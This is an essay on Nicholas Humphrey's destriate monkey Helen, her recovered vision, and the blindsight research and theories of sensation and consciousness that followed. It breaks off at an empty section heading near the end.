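# Helen, Nicholas Humphrey's monkey who could see without a striate cortex

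## Helen's operation, training and recovered vision

Helen was a rhesus monkey who lost almost all of her striate cortex in an operation at Cambridge in the 1960s and afterwards learned to find her way about by sight. The striate cortex (also called primary visual cortex, or V1) is the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the visual signals reaching the cortex. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz removed it to study what monkeys can do without it, and a year later Helen still seemed completely blind. Then Nicholas Humphrey, one of Weiskrantz's doctoral students, began to sit and play with her and offer her food, and found that she responded to things she could only have detected by eye. By the early 1970s she could run around obstacles and pick currants off the floor.

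Helen's recovery prompted Weiskrantz to test people with damage to the same area, which led to the discovery of blindsight, the ability to respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where the person reports seeing nothing. Humphrey later built a theory of consciousness around what he thought Helen lacked. Both developments started from evidence of what she could and could not do, almost all of which comes from Humphrey's work with her.

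### Two routes from the eye

Signals travel from the mammalian eye to the brain along two main routes. In monkeys and people, the larger route runs through a relay station, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the striate cortex, which contains a fine-grained map of the visual field and feeds more than thirty other visual areas. The other route, which evolved much earlier, runs to the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Fish, frogs and reptiles see with the optic tectum, the counterpart of the superior colliculus. Removing the striate cortex blocks the first route but leaves the second open. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) recalls wondering, when he met Helen, why she should not be able to see with her superior colliculus when a frog can see with its tectum.

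Earlier researchers had tested monkeys without a striate cortex and found that they did not see. The argument went back to the nineteenth century. In 1886 the physiologist David Ferrier claimed to have removed most of both occipital lobes, where the striate cortex lies, without noticeably harming his monkeys' sight. Hermann Munk's experiments indicated the opposite, and his view prevailed. Weiskrantz's history of the subject, *Roots of blindsight* (2004), reports that William James concluded from the evidence of the time that sight without the striate cortex was impossible in humans and doubtful at best in monkeys.

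Heinrich Klüver, a psychologist in Chicago, gave the doctrine its modern form in the 1940s. His destriate monkeys (monkeys without a striate cortex) could still tell a brighter display from a dimmer one, but they seemed to respond only to the total amount of light entering the eye. An animal with such vision can't distinguish a small bright patch from a large dim one that delivers the same amount of light, or tell where either patch is. It can learn to press a lever when the room gets brighter, but it can't reach for a piece of apple by sight.

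Weiskrantz already had grounds for thinking this too bleak. In 1963 he had described a young destriate monkey that could still use the amount of contour in a display, which a light meter does not register. In the same decade Alan Cowey, another of his doctoral students, mapped the visual fields of monkeys that had lost only part of the striate cortex, or all of it on one side. The blind regions retained some sensitivity. According to *Roots of blindsight*, this sensitivity was poorest at the centre and continued to improve over several months of testing, while the regions themselves gradually shrank. Cowey also found that the monkeys improved only if they kept practising, which suggests that many of the earlier experiments may have failed because the experimenters tested their animals too soon or stopped too early.

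Humphrey's own experiments gave him a further reason for doubt. He had been recording from single cells in the superior colliculus of monkeys while showing them visual targets. The cells responded to moving targets, and those near the surface of the colliculus had small receptive fields, so each responded only to things in its own small patch of the scene. Together, such cells carry a good deal of information about where something is and whether it is moving, which Klüver's light meter leaves out. Helen still had her colliculus. If hers worked like the ones Humphrey was recording from, her brain contained a usable map of moving things, and it would be odd if she could do nothing with it.

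This was a reason to investigate, but little more. The colliculus also receives signals from the visual cortex, so its cells might behave differently once that cortex is gone. Other structures could also have helped her. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* (Bridge et al., 2019) lists several pathways that bypass V1, including direct connections to visual areas further forward in the cortex from the lateral geniculate nucleus and from the pulvinar, a neighbouring part of the thalamus. The geniculate connections that survive an operation like Helen's are sparse, but they reach most of those areas. Humphrey credits her recovery to the ancient midbrain system. That system may well have been mainly responsible, but nothing he did with Helen could separate its contribution from that of the remaining cortical areas, which were still receiving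 some input.

### The training

Humphrey got his opportunity when Weiskrantz left for a conference. Helen was not his project, and he has since remarked that perhaps he should have left it alone. His method was hardly an experiment. He kept the monkey company and gave her a treat for any attempt to engage with him by sight, which made it worthwhile for her to try. In a formal test, an animal gets nothing for a wrong response, and one that has lived for a year as if blind has little reason to make the attempt.

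Humphrey's two accounts of those first days do not quite match. In 2025 he mentioned only Helen, and wrote that she was reaching for pieces of apple within a few hours. In *The Thick Moment*, Humphrey (1996) described two blind monkeys and wrote that it took a couple of days to become clear that they were "not so blind at all". They followed his hand with their eyes when he moved it in front of their faces, and soon afterwards they were taking apple from it. The 1996 account is probably right about the number, because the paper that came out of this work has "monkeys" in its title. Either a few hours or a few days is surprisingly quick for an animal that had seemed blind since her operation.

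The earlier account also contains the only control that Humphrey mentions for this stage. When he turned the lights down, the monkeys could no longer reach for the apple successfully, so they were not relying on its smell or the sound of his sleeve. They must also have been detecting more than the overall level of light, because reaching to the right place requires information about where the apple is.

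Within a week Helen was reaching out to touch a small flashing light. Within a few months, Humphrey recalls, he had the monkeys grasping any small moving object. He and Weiskrantz published the result in *Nature* in 1967 as "Vision in monkeys after removal of the striate cortex", and many of their colleagues were amazed. The early successes all involved things that moved or flashed, which is roughly what one would predict from the recordings in the colliculus. Helen's later progress to small stationary objects, such as currants on a floor, went somewhat beyond what the recordings had given Humphrey reason to expect, although when a monkey walks about, the images of stationary objects also move across its eyes.

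After the *Nature* paper, Humphrey continued with Helen alone. He took her with him to a post at Oxford in 1967 and back to Cambridge in 1970. That year he published a second paper, "What the frog's eye tells the monkey's brain". The title plays on a famous 1959 study, "What the frog's eye tells the frog's brain", in which Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects such as flies. It reflects Humphrey's hypothesis that Helen was getting by with the kind of vision a frog has.

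By this time Helen had become what Humphrey calls a friend and a pet, and he describes taking her for walks in the countryside. The walks were probably good training too, because she had to judge distances and steer around things, which a caged monkey has little reason to do. By the end of her training, he could let her loose in an arena full of obstacles with peanuts or currants scattered on the floor, and she would run about collecting the food and avoiding the obstacles. She could also catch a passing fly. Humphrey believed she had three-dimensional vision and thought her in many respects indistinguishable from a normal monkey.

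In 1972 *New Scientist* put Helen on its cover as "A blind monkey that sees everything". The full case study, *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (Humphrey, 1974), followed two years later. Humphrey gives the length of the study as eight years in its abstract, but as seven in both later accounts. None of the three includes a start or end date. He first met Helen about a year after her operation, so the whole difference may come from counting from the operation rather than from their first session, or it may equally be due to rounding. The work cannot have been continuous, because he spent several months of 1971 at a gorilla research camp in central Africa.

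Film of Helen in the arena survives. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who later worked with Humphrey, recalls in his 2023 memoir that the two of them showed it to a seminar of psychologists and philosophers, and nobody guessed that the monkey was cortically blind. This is good evidence that her movements looked normal to educated people who did not know what to look for, but weak evidence that her sight was normal. She was doing what she had practised most, in a place she knew, and running about without bumping into things is a poor test of what an animal sees.

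### What she could not do

More demanding tests showed that Helen could not discriminate shapes in any detail or recognise objects. Bridge et al. summarise the 1974 findings by saying that she could navigate but could not recognise faces or food. She spent her sessions collecting currants, but she could do this without recognising them because she went for small things on the floor, and most of those were currants. The evidence is an observation that Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, take from Humphrey's paper. When a piece of black tape was stuck to the floor among the obstacles, Helen tried to pick it up. As she roamed the arena, she tried again whenever she caught sight of it, each time as though the tape were "a new discovery".

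A normal monkey would have tried the tape once and remembered that the object by that obstacle was no good. Helen seemed to have no lasting framework in which the tape could have a position, and Humphrey concluded that her visual space was "self-centered", meaning that she knew where a thing was relative to herself at that moment but lost track of it when she moved on. Her failure to recognise objects cannot by itself explain her behaviour, because an animal that cannot tell tape from food could still learn to avoid a particular spot if it could tell that it had returned there. However, the tape alone does not rule out a failure of memory.

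Monkeys can normally grab an object they see out of the corner of an eye. Pennartz and colleagues report that Helen could detect an object at the edge of her view well enough to turn her eyes to it, but she had to look straight at it before she could reach for it. Information from the periphery got to the system that moves the eyes, but apparently not to the one that guides the hand.

Humphrey did not believe the magazine's headline, and called his own article in the issue "Seeing and nothingness". He found it hard to say what was missing, but his hunch was that Helen doubted that she could see. She seemed unsure of herself, and if something upset or frightened her she would stumble about as if she were in the dark again. Animals with normal sight do not usually lose it when they are afraid. However, this is the least controlled of the recorded observations of Helen. Seeing was difficult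 for her, and a frightened animal may do badly at any difficult skill.

### Focal and ambient vision

In 1974 Humphrey summed up this mixture of abilities with a distinction that the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen had introduced a few years earlier. Focal vision examines a small part of the scene closely and identifies what is there. Ambient vision takes in the layout of the space around the body and guides movement through it. Someone who reads a letter while walking down a crowded street uses focal vision to read and ambient vision to get through the crowd. Humphrey concluded that Helen had permanently lost focal vision but kept the capacity for ambient vision.

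The distinction explains how Helen could steer around an obstacle without being able to identify it, and why years of practice made her so much better at getting about but still left her unable to tell one face from another. It fits the tape and the reaching less well. Keeping track of where things are while moving among them would seem to depend on ambient vision, as would noticing something off to one side and reaching for it, but Helen could do neither. It would be more accurate to say that she kept part of ambient vision, enough to steer by from one moment to the next, and in his abstract Humphrey describes her recovered behaviour as effective "though limited".

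Humphrey also described the capacity for ambient vision, in parentheses, as "initially unexpressed". On this view, Helen's brain was capable of ambient vision from the day of the operation, and she learned to use it over the following years. Alternatively, the training may have changed her visual system by strengthening connections that had been too weak to be of use. Her first successes came within hours or days, which favours Humphrey's view because it left little time for rewiring. Her slow improvement over the following years, and the shrinking blind regions Cowey reported, are easier to explain if training did change the visual system to some degree. Both could easily be true, and we cannot tell from Helen's behaviour alone how much each contributed.

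### How much one monkey can show

The 1974 abstract describes the striate cortex as "almost totally removed". The striate cortex maps the visual field, so a surviving fragment can leave more or less ordinary sight in the corresponding part of the field. A monkey could learn to point that part at things, and an observer might mistake the result for vision without a striate cortex. The way Helen reached counts somewhat against this. If she had been relying on an area of sight away from the centre of her gaze, she ought to have looked slightly past her target to bring it into that area, but she looked straight at it. Spared sight at the very centre would be harder to rule out on these grounds, but it fits poorly with her inability to make out shapes, the task central vision is best at.

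The training raises a different difficulty because Humphrey was Helen's teacher, her companion and the judge of her progress, and by his own account her performance depended on her state of mind. Turning down the lights showed that she was using her eyes, but it did not rule out that she sometimes watched him for hints. That possibility casts little doubt on her ability to pick up currants at a run, but it casts more doubt on his impressions of how confident or doubtful she was.

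Later research on other monkeys supports the main point. In *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades* (2021), researchers removed V1 on one side only in three macaques. Immediately after the operation, the monkeys had clear difficulty making saccades (quick jumps of the eyes) to targets on the affected side. Within a few months they could locate the targets again, and at about six months they scored above 80% on a standard test. Because these animals still had one good half of the visual field and were not tested on running around an arena, the result is better confirmation of the 1967 finding than of what the film shows.

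Bridge and her colleagues came across the closest parallel to Helen by accident. Monkey S, a seven-year-old female macaque, leapt between the perches of her enclosure like any other monkey but made almost no progress on a touchscreen. Seated in front of one, she took 33 minutes to complete 40 rewarded trials, when other monkeys would be expected to complete nearly 100 in 18 to 25 minutes. A brain scan showed that she had almost no V1, and she had probably lacked it since around the time of her birth. Yet a clinical neurologist and two neuroscientists who watched her in her enclosure saw nothing unusual in how she moved about or turned towards other monkeys and people. There were some hints that she did not fix her eyes on things in the typical way, though nobody measured this. She would also run past treats repeatedly and snatch them with a sideways reach, whereas a normal monkey would come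 forward, look and take hold.

Monkey S makes Helen's feats in the arena easier to believe, but also makes her training look less essential than Humphrey's account suggests, because monkey S did not have seven years of being taught to see. Age may account for the difference. Helen lost her striate cortex as an adult, and Bridge et al. cite earlier work in which macaques operated on at two months kept more of their vision than macaques operated on as adults. Scans of monkey S showed that the pathways that bypass V1 were of ordinary strength, with little sign that they had grown to make up for the loss. If ordinary pathways are enough for a monkey to get about, Helen probably had what she needed from the start, which would fit Humphrey's phrase "initially unexpressed". However, a brain that has never had a V1 is an imperfect guide to one that lost it in adulthood.

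Humphrey did not repeat the study with another monkey. He had become uneasy about working on animals with brain lesions and, as he tells it, no longer wanted to do experiments that hurt them so much. He began studying which colours monkeys prefer.

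## Humphrey's view: Helen perceived without sensation

Helen's recovery was hard to square with reports from people with damage to the striate cortex, who said they were blind in the corresponding part of the visual field. Their doctors accepted these reports. Perhaps the human brain depended on the striate cortex in a way that the monkey brain did not. But researchers had also tested the two species differently. Doctors asked patients whether they saw a light, but experimenters couldn't ask a monkey, so they gave it a choice and rewarded the right answer. Patients might do as well as Helen on the monkey's test. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, recalls that researchers did discover blindsight in people with methods originally designed for animals.

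### Patient DB

Weiskrantz's first patient, known by the initials DB, had a malformed tangle of blood vessels at the back of his right hemisphere, which surgeons removed in 1973, when he was in his early thirties. Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, cite surgical notes suggesting that the excision ran about 6 cm forward from the rear tip of the brain and took most of the cortex in which the striate area lies. The operation relieved his symptoms but cost him the left half of his visual field. (Humphrey's 2025 article has the sides the wrong way round.)

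DB insisted that he saw nothing on that side. According to Humphrey, Weiskrantz overcame DB's protests by asking him to guess what he would be seeing if he could see. This is a forced-choice test, in which the subject must pick one of the given answers on every trial, even when it feels like guessing.

Weiskrantz and three colleagues, Warrington, Sanders and Marshall, published the results in *Brain* in 1974. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* gives the order of the experiments. The researchers flashed a light in the blind field, and DB moved his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but when he reached for the place with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He then guessed which of two stimuli was in front of him, such as an X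 or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line. He scored well above chance, and did better with bigger stimuli.

Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, collects several of DB's comments on these tasks from the *Brain* paper. DB reported a "feeling" that the stimulus was pointing one way or the other, or that it was "smooth" (the O) or "jagged" (the X). When he had to tell red from green, he answered "green" if he felt more strongly that something was there, and "red" if he felt there was nothing. Yet he had no confidence in any of this. Scientific American reports that he was astonished to learn how often he had been right, because he had thought his guesses were completely random.

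His abilities were narrower than the list of tasks suggests. Humphrey writes that DB could guess the shape of an object, but Weiskrantz had abandoned that idea by 1987. Phillips explains that DB's scores fell to chance when the two figures contained lines at matching angles. He couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or a square from a rectangle unless the rectangle was very elongated. He had apparently been telling the X from the O by the slant of the lines, and in this he resembled Helen.

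Three decades later DB was still guessing well. In tests from around 2003, Trevethan and colleagues showed him a small, faint patch of stripes during one of two intervals, and he had to say which. He was right 87% of the time when the patch was in his blind field, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, when it was at the equivalent place in his sighted field. He also pressed a key to report whether he had been aware of anything, and he reported awareness on 80% of the blind-field trials. He described it as a feeling that a finger was pointing through the screen, and denied that it was anything like seeing. When the experimenters mixed blind-field and sighted-field trials together, he reported no awareness but still scored 84% in the blind field. He said the blind-field trials were "no problem, I'm just guessing", but the sighted-field trials tired him.

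DB is not an entirely clear case of blindsight. Metal clips in his brain have prevented anyone from mapping the damage carefully. Some sight returned in the upper part of his blind field in 1976, although on a standard test in 2003 the entire left half of his visual field was again blind. He has also reported afterimages. Cowey remarked in 2010 that it would be ironic if the discovery of blindsight turned out to rest on a patient who did not have it.

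### Who discovered blindsight

Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost reported this kind of sight in people in 1973, before Weiskrantz's group did. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, their patients said they could see nothing in the affected part of the visual field, but located stimuli there correctly when asked to guess. Weiskrantz's group named it blindsight, a term Scientific American traces to a 1974 article in *The Lancet*, and tested DB far more thoroughly than anyone had tested such a patient before.

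Dennett credits Humphrey with the discovery, which is generous, because blindsight requires a report of seeing nothing and Helen could not give one. Humphrey does deserve credit for getting Helen to use her eyes. That work led Weiskrantz to DB, and without it he might never have pressed DB to guess. Pöppel and colleagues made the first report of residual vision in people who denied seeing, and Weiskrantz's group established and named the phenomenon. Humphrey's own account also credits Weiskrantz with the experiments on DB.

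### Sensation and perception

In 1972 Humphrey had only a hunch that Helen doubted she could see. After the case of DB, he could describe what he thought she had been missing, using a distinction that goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid held that the senses have two separate functions, to make us feel and to make us perceive. When we smell a rose, he argued, the sensation exists only in our minds, while the perception concerns something in the rose.

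Humphrey treats perception and sensation as two kinds of representation that the brain produces. Perception represents what is happening in the outside world, while sensation represents what is happening to the subject at the sense organs and how the subject feels about it.

Suppose a driver stops at a red light at night. She perceives that there is a lamp across the junction, that it is lit, and that it is red. These are facts about the lamp, and they would be true even if she weren't there. She also has a sensation of red light arriving at her eyes, in a particular part of her visual field, and stirring her up a little. If she puts on tinted glasses, the sensation changes, but she still perceives the same red lamp. A driver with perception alone would know that the light was red and could stop for it, but she would not feel any redness and might wonder how she knew.

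DB's case seems to show that the driver could lose the sensation of the lamp and still know about it, although it is natural to assume that the knowledge comes from the sensation. If DB could locate a light without any visual sensation of it, the brain must be able to get from the eye to facts about the world by a route that does not pass through sensation.

DB's performance with colours fits the scheme less neatly. He told a red light from a green one by noticing which gave him a stronger feeling of something being there, and used this as a code for the answer, rather than simply knowing the colours. So he perceived less than the imaginary driver, and he had some kind of feeling, even if he would not call it visual. Humphrey can reply that a feeling about a stimulus is different from a sensation of light. This may be right, but then the evidence for perception without sensation depends on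 how much weight we give to DB's insistence that what he had was nothing like seeing.

### From DB to Helen

Humphrey concluded by analogy with DB that Helen probably lacked visual sensations. DB could respond to things in his blind field but reported no visual sensation of them. Helen had lost the same area of cortex and had the same sort of residual ability, although she had no way of telling anyone what she experienced.

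This analogy is reasonable because rhesus monkeys and people have similar visual systems, so losing the same part should affect them similarly. Humphrey also had a clue from Helen's behaviour, since the doubt he thought he saw in her resembles DB's belief that he was guessing.

But the two cases differ in several ways. DB lost the striate cortex on one side, while Helen lost nearly all of it on both. Weiskrantz notes that damage to this area in humans almost always extends to neighbouring regions, so DB may have lost abilities that Helen kept. DB reached accurately into his blind field but moved his eyes there poorly, roughly the reverse of Helen's pattern with things at the edge of her view. Helen also did far more with her sight than DB did in the laboratory. These differences don't show that Helen had sensations, but each makes DB's testimony a less reliable guide to what it was like to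 be her.

### How sensation might have evolved

If Helen and DB show that an animal can perceive without sensation, then sensation is something additional to perception, and we need to explain where it came from. Humphrey has been working on an explanation for about fifty years. In a method he calls forward engineering, he starts with an animal that has no sensations and looks for a series of small changes, each a plausible product of natural selection, that would lead to an animal like us.

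Humphrey begins with something like an amoeba floating in an ancient sea. Light falls on it, chemicals stick to it, and waves press against it. Some of these events are good for the animal and others are bad, so it evolves a different response to each. Red light produces one kind of wriggle and salt another. At first the wriggles occur around the spot where the stimulus lands, and later a central system controls them. Humphrey calls these responses "sentition". They are evaluations of the stimulus, because the animal wriggles one way for good stimuli and another for bad ones, but they are reflexes, and there is nothing in the animal's mind yet.

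Later the animal's life becomes more complicated, and a record of what is happening to it would help it plan. An animal that always wriggles in a particular way to red light can work out from that wriggle that red light is falling on it. It only needs to keep a copy of the motor command and infer the stimulus from it. Physiologists call such a copy an efference copy, and brains use them for other purposes, such as telling the effects of one's own movements from changes in the world. Humphrey thinks sensation's forerunner was this process, in which the animal finds out what is happening to it by monitoring how it responds. At this stage the result has no special felt quality.

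Eventually the animal no longer wants to recoil every time it meets red light, but it still needs to know that the light is there and that it is menacing. So the command to recoil now goes to the brain's map of the body, where signals from the sense organs arrive, instead of to the muscles. The response has become virtual, but the animal can still monitor it to learn about the light.

The command now goes to the place where the sensory signals that trigger it come in, so the signals and the command form a loop. Humphrey considers this side effect crucial. Activity can go round the loop repeatedly and outlast the stimulus, which he thinks explains why a sensation seems to fill a "thick moment" of time instead of an instant.

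He also suggests a mathematical model in which the way the loop transmits activity depends on what the activity was on its previous trip round. The simplest form is the delay differential equation dx/dt = F(x(t), x(t − τ)), where x is the level of activity, t is the time and τ is the time a signal takes to go round the loop. Predicting what such a system will do next requires knowing x over the whole of the last interval τ, which is why so simple a loop can behave in very complicated ways. Depending on the delay and the function F, the activity may settle down, cycle, or wander irregularly within limits. An attractor is a pattern of activity to which the system returns and in which it then stays. Small changes to the circuit can change the attractor dramatically, so natural selection would have had a wide range of attractors to act on.

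Humphrey calls the special attractor that this process produced in our ancestors the "ipsundrum", a coinage that suggests a conundrum the brain creates for itself. It still carries information about the stimulus, but the subject reads it as a sensation with a felt quality that seems impossible to explain.

The theory would explain Helen's case quite well if the loop for vision runs through the map in the striate cortex. Removing the striate cortex would then break the loop and abolish visual sensation, while the route through the midbrain would still provide perception. But nobody has identified the loop in an animal or recorded it stopping after such an operation. Humphrey calls the sequence "something of a try-on" and says it can be only partly right at best. He offers it as a proof of principle that a materialist explanation is possible, and it is useful for that purpose. The early steps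 involve mechanisms that biologists already recognise, but the attractor is much more speculative.

### What sensation is for

If natural selection produced such an elaborate feature, it must have a function. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that it had one, since as far as anybody knew our minds could do everything they do just as well without being conscious. Humphrey draws the opposite lesson from what DB said about his accurate guesses, though the guesses themselves might seem to support Fodor. DB did not regard himself as the source of his correct answers, and Humphrey describes him as having the ability to see without owning it.

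Humphrey then asks what would happen if every sense were like this, so that a person had blind touch and blind hearing as well as blindsight. He thinks that nothing she perceived would seem to involve her, and that her sense of self would disappear. He cites David Hume, who reported that whenever he looked for himself he found only some particular experience, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. On Humphrey's view, sensation gives an animal a self that matters to it. An animal that values its own existence will take more trouble to preserve it. It may also come to suppose that others of its kind have selves, and be able to work out what they are feeling by imagining itself in their place. Humphrey thinks this would have been a great advantage to social animals.

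The evidence from blindsight supports only a small part of this. DB disowned his vision in half of the visual field, but his sense of himself was otherwise intact, so we can't infer from his case what would happen to a person who lost all sensation. What he said also has a more ordinary explanation. Anyone who keeps giving right answers without knowing where they come from will be inclined to call it guessing and will be surprised by the score, whether or not felt sensations are what normally make our perceptions our own.

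### Why should a loop feel like anything?

Many readers will have a more basic objection, which is that loops of brain activity and attractors are physical processes, and we can describe them in as much detail as we like without finding any reason why having one should feel like something.

Humphrey replies that this is the wrong thing to look for. He thinks a sensation is an idea, a way in which the brain represents something, and a representation need not have the properties it represents. The text of *Moby Dick* tells a story about a white whale, but the text is neither white nor whale-like. In his account, the attractor is like the text, a further mental process interprets it, and "phenomenal redness" belongs to the interpretation. Theories that claim a conscious experience is identical to a physical state of the brain do have to find the redness of red among the properties of that state.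 His main example is integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in the brain. He denies that his own view makes sensation an illusion, because the subject gets correct information about what is happening to her, with what he calls a meta-physical commentary added.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects to find something red in the brain. It also gives scientists the more manageable task of explaining why we represent our sensations as having such peculiar qualities. But *Moby Dick* is read by people who already have minds. Humphrey's attractor needs a reader too, and the objector will want to know why there is anything it is like to be that reader. His reply will satisfy someone who thinks that feeling a sensation is just representing it as felt, but someone who thinks that feeling is something more will say that he has changed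 the subject. I doubt that anything about the loop could settle this, because the two sides could agree on every detail of how it works.

### The 2025 revision

For most of his career Humphrey used Helen as an example of what sight is like without consciousness. He qualified this in 2025, after going back to his old films and finding moments when Helen seemed to dither. In one, she comes up to an obstacle, pauses, leans left and then right, and finally goes left. In another, she stares at a peanut just out of reach, gets ready to stretch out her arm, and then holds back. Humphrey thinks it is natural to describe her as choosing, and that she could only have chosen between alternatives if she was in some sense conscious of them.

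He calls this cognitive consciousness, by which he means having access to one's own mental representations and using them to make decisions, with or without any felt quality. His model for it is global workspace theory. The brain does many things at once, mostly in specialised systems that share little information with one another. According to the theory, a few of the brain's representations enter a shared workspace, where the whole system can use them. In Humphrey's version, a central processor surveys the workspace, combines information from different sources and makes decisions. Helen's workspace might have contained representations of the obstacle and of a way round it on either side. Many supporters of the theory think it explains consciousness in general. Humphrey is fairly sure that the model is right, but thinks it leaves out felt quality entirely, so Helen could have had the workspace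 without the sensations.

If Helen knew what she was seeing, it is odd that DB and most other patients say they don't. Humphrey thinks this is because nearly all of them have damage on only one side, and their normal vision on the other side is so much more vivid that it keeps them from noticing that they also have access to what is in the blind field. Helen had no normal vision left to interfere. As support, he cites a patient known as TN, who lost the striate cortex on both sides and comments on what is in front of him without prompting. He also cites recent work by Takashi Isa and a colleague, who conclude from experiments on monkeys that working memory and associative learning are possible in blindsight.

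The explanation is plausible, and it fits one result from DB's later tests, in which he stopped reporting awareness of the faint stripes when trials in his sighted field were mixed in. The films are weaker evidence. An animal whose remaining vision responded best to movement would lean from side to side, because leaning moves the images of stationary objects across its eyes. Helen may have been trying to get a better view of the obstacle. The aborted reach for the peanut could be a choice, or a movement that was cancelled when the distance proved too great. Two short clips, picked out by someone who knew her well and was looking for signs of thought, aren't enough to decide between these readings.

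The revision also creates a difficulty for Humphrey's older claim that Helen had no visual sensations. He inferred this from DB, who had similar damage and said he had none. He now holds that DB was a poor guide to whether Helen knew what she was seeing, because DB's normal vision on one side interfered. But if normal vision on one side can keep a patient from noticing what he knows about the other, it might also keep him from noticing faint sensations there. Humphrey needs a reason to trust DB's denial of sensation while discounting his denial of knowledge. TN is a much better witness for him than DB, because TN has no normal vision to interfere and says he has no visual sensations.

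## Was Helen's vision really without experience?

Humphrey's claim that Helen had no visual sensations rests mainly on the analogy with DB, because her own behaviour adds little evidence. A monkey that reaches accurately for a light may be seeing it in the ordinary way or, like DB, may locate it without any experience of seeing it, and the reaching will look much the same. For about twenty years after the tests on DB, nobody found a good way to ask a monkey whether it had seen anything.

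### Asking a monkey whether it saw a light

Alan Cowey, who had mapped the blind regions of monkeys in the 1960s, and Petra Stoerig, a German neurobiologist, solved the problem and published the result in *Nature* in 1995. Cowey recalls in his autobiography that they needed a task in which the animal could answer yes or no. Their three macaques had each lost the striate cortex on one side, so, like DB, each had one normal and one affected half of the visual field.

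*Blindsight in monkeys, lost and (perhaps) found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes a location task the monkeys did. A monkey touched a square in the middle of a screen to start a trial. A light then flashed in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching the place where it had been. The monkeys got more than 90% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even when the light fell in the affected half.

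The light/no-light task was the same except that on some trials no light appeared, and then the monkey had to touch a large white square that stayed on the screen. The monkeys learned this with lights in their normal half. Cowey and Stoerig then occasionally showed lights in the affected half. Touching such a light would still have earned a reward, and the monkeys had already shown they could do it, but they touched the white square instead. Cowey and Stoerig (1997) report in *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* that all three monkeys did this with lights bright enough to be well above threshold.

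This is strikingly like a patient who points to a light and says there was nothing there. But the monkey had only two answers to choose from, and it had learned both of them with normal vision. If something faint and peculiar happened in the affected half, "no light" may have been the nearer of the two. Later timings of the same monkeys suggest that something did happen: they took longer to touch the white square after a light in the affected half than after a true blank. So "no light" shows that the monkey did not treat the flash as one of the lights it knew. It does not show that the monkey experienced nothing. (A "light" response would not have proved experience either, since an engineer could build a simple detector that gave the right answer.)

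The monkeys may also not have been paying attention. Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, point out that the location task only requires the monkey to touch whatever flashes, while the light/no-light task also requires it to remember what to do when nothing flashes. They suggest that this extra demand on memory narrowed the animals' attention, so that they missed flashes they would have consciously seen in the location task. One of Cowey and Stoerig's own results fits this rather well. When they showed a light in each half at once, two of the three monkeys consistently ignored the one in the affected half.

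Allen-Hermanson accepts that the experiments left this possibility open, but doubts it because the striate cortex is an unlikely place to find a deficit in working memory. He is also puzzled about why, if the monkeys had blindsight, they stopped touching the lights, since they did not need to be conscious of a light to touch it. He conjectures that a conscious judgment that nothing is there can suppress an unconscious reach. As a remedy, he proposed making the animals perform both tasks on the same stimulus, which is more or less what later researchers did.

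### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips thinks the human patients do have conscious vision in the affected field, contrary to the usual description, but that it is so poor and so unlike ordinary sight that they don't acknowledge it. He confines his argument to people, but if he is right, Humphrey can no longer infer from DB's case that Helen lacked visual sensations.

The idea of perception without awareness is older than blindsight. In 1898 the psychologist Boris Sidis reported that people could guess the identity of things they said were too dim or too far away to see. He concluded that each of us has a second, hidden self that perceives what the waking self cannot. Later psychologists suggested that Sidis's subjects had a weak conscious impression, enough to improve their guesses but not enough for them to say they had seen anything.

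Signal detection theory assumes that the visual system always produces some internal activity, which varies at random even when there is nothing to see. A stimulus raises this activity on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average activity with and without a stimulus, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is how strong the activity must be before the subject says "yes, I saw it". Two people with the same d′ can give very different reports if one is more cautious.

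Suppose that d′ is 1.5 and that the subject is strict, with a criterion 2.5 standard deviations above the noise average. The criterion is then one standard deviation above the average for a stimulus. If Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, the results are:

- "yes" when there is a stimulus: 1 − Φ(2.5 − 1.5) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%
- "yes" when there is nothing: 1 − Φ(2.5) ≈ 0.6%
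- correct in a two-alternative forced choice: Φ(1.5/√2) ≈ Φ(1.06) ≈ 86%

The last figure doesn't depend on the criterion. In a forced choice the subject compares two intervals, or two places, and picks the one with more activity. The difference between them averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of √2 because both are noisy, and the subject is right whenever it is above zero. Raising the criterion by one more standard deviation would cut the "yes" answers to about 2% and leave the forced-choice score at 86%, which is close to DB's 84% on the trials where he reported no awareness.

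So a high score combined with a denial of seeing doesn't show whether the subject saw anything. The model represents activity as a number, and nothing in the mathematics determines whether that activity is conscious. Phillips needs further evidence that the subject consciously saw something, and some of it comes from changing how researchers ask subjects what they saw.

In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) obtained the usual blindsight results from a patient, GR, in two experiments, but a third suggested that her vision was conscious but badly degraded. Another patient, SL, had lost the striate cortex on the left side. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) found in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* that she appeared to have either blindsight or degraded conscious vision, depending on how they measured her awareness. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious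 awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight patients at least occasionally reported either conscious vision in the blind field or some non-visual sensation when a stimulus appeared. Four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One patient said they "barely could see images".

### Is the remaining awareness visual?

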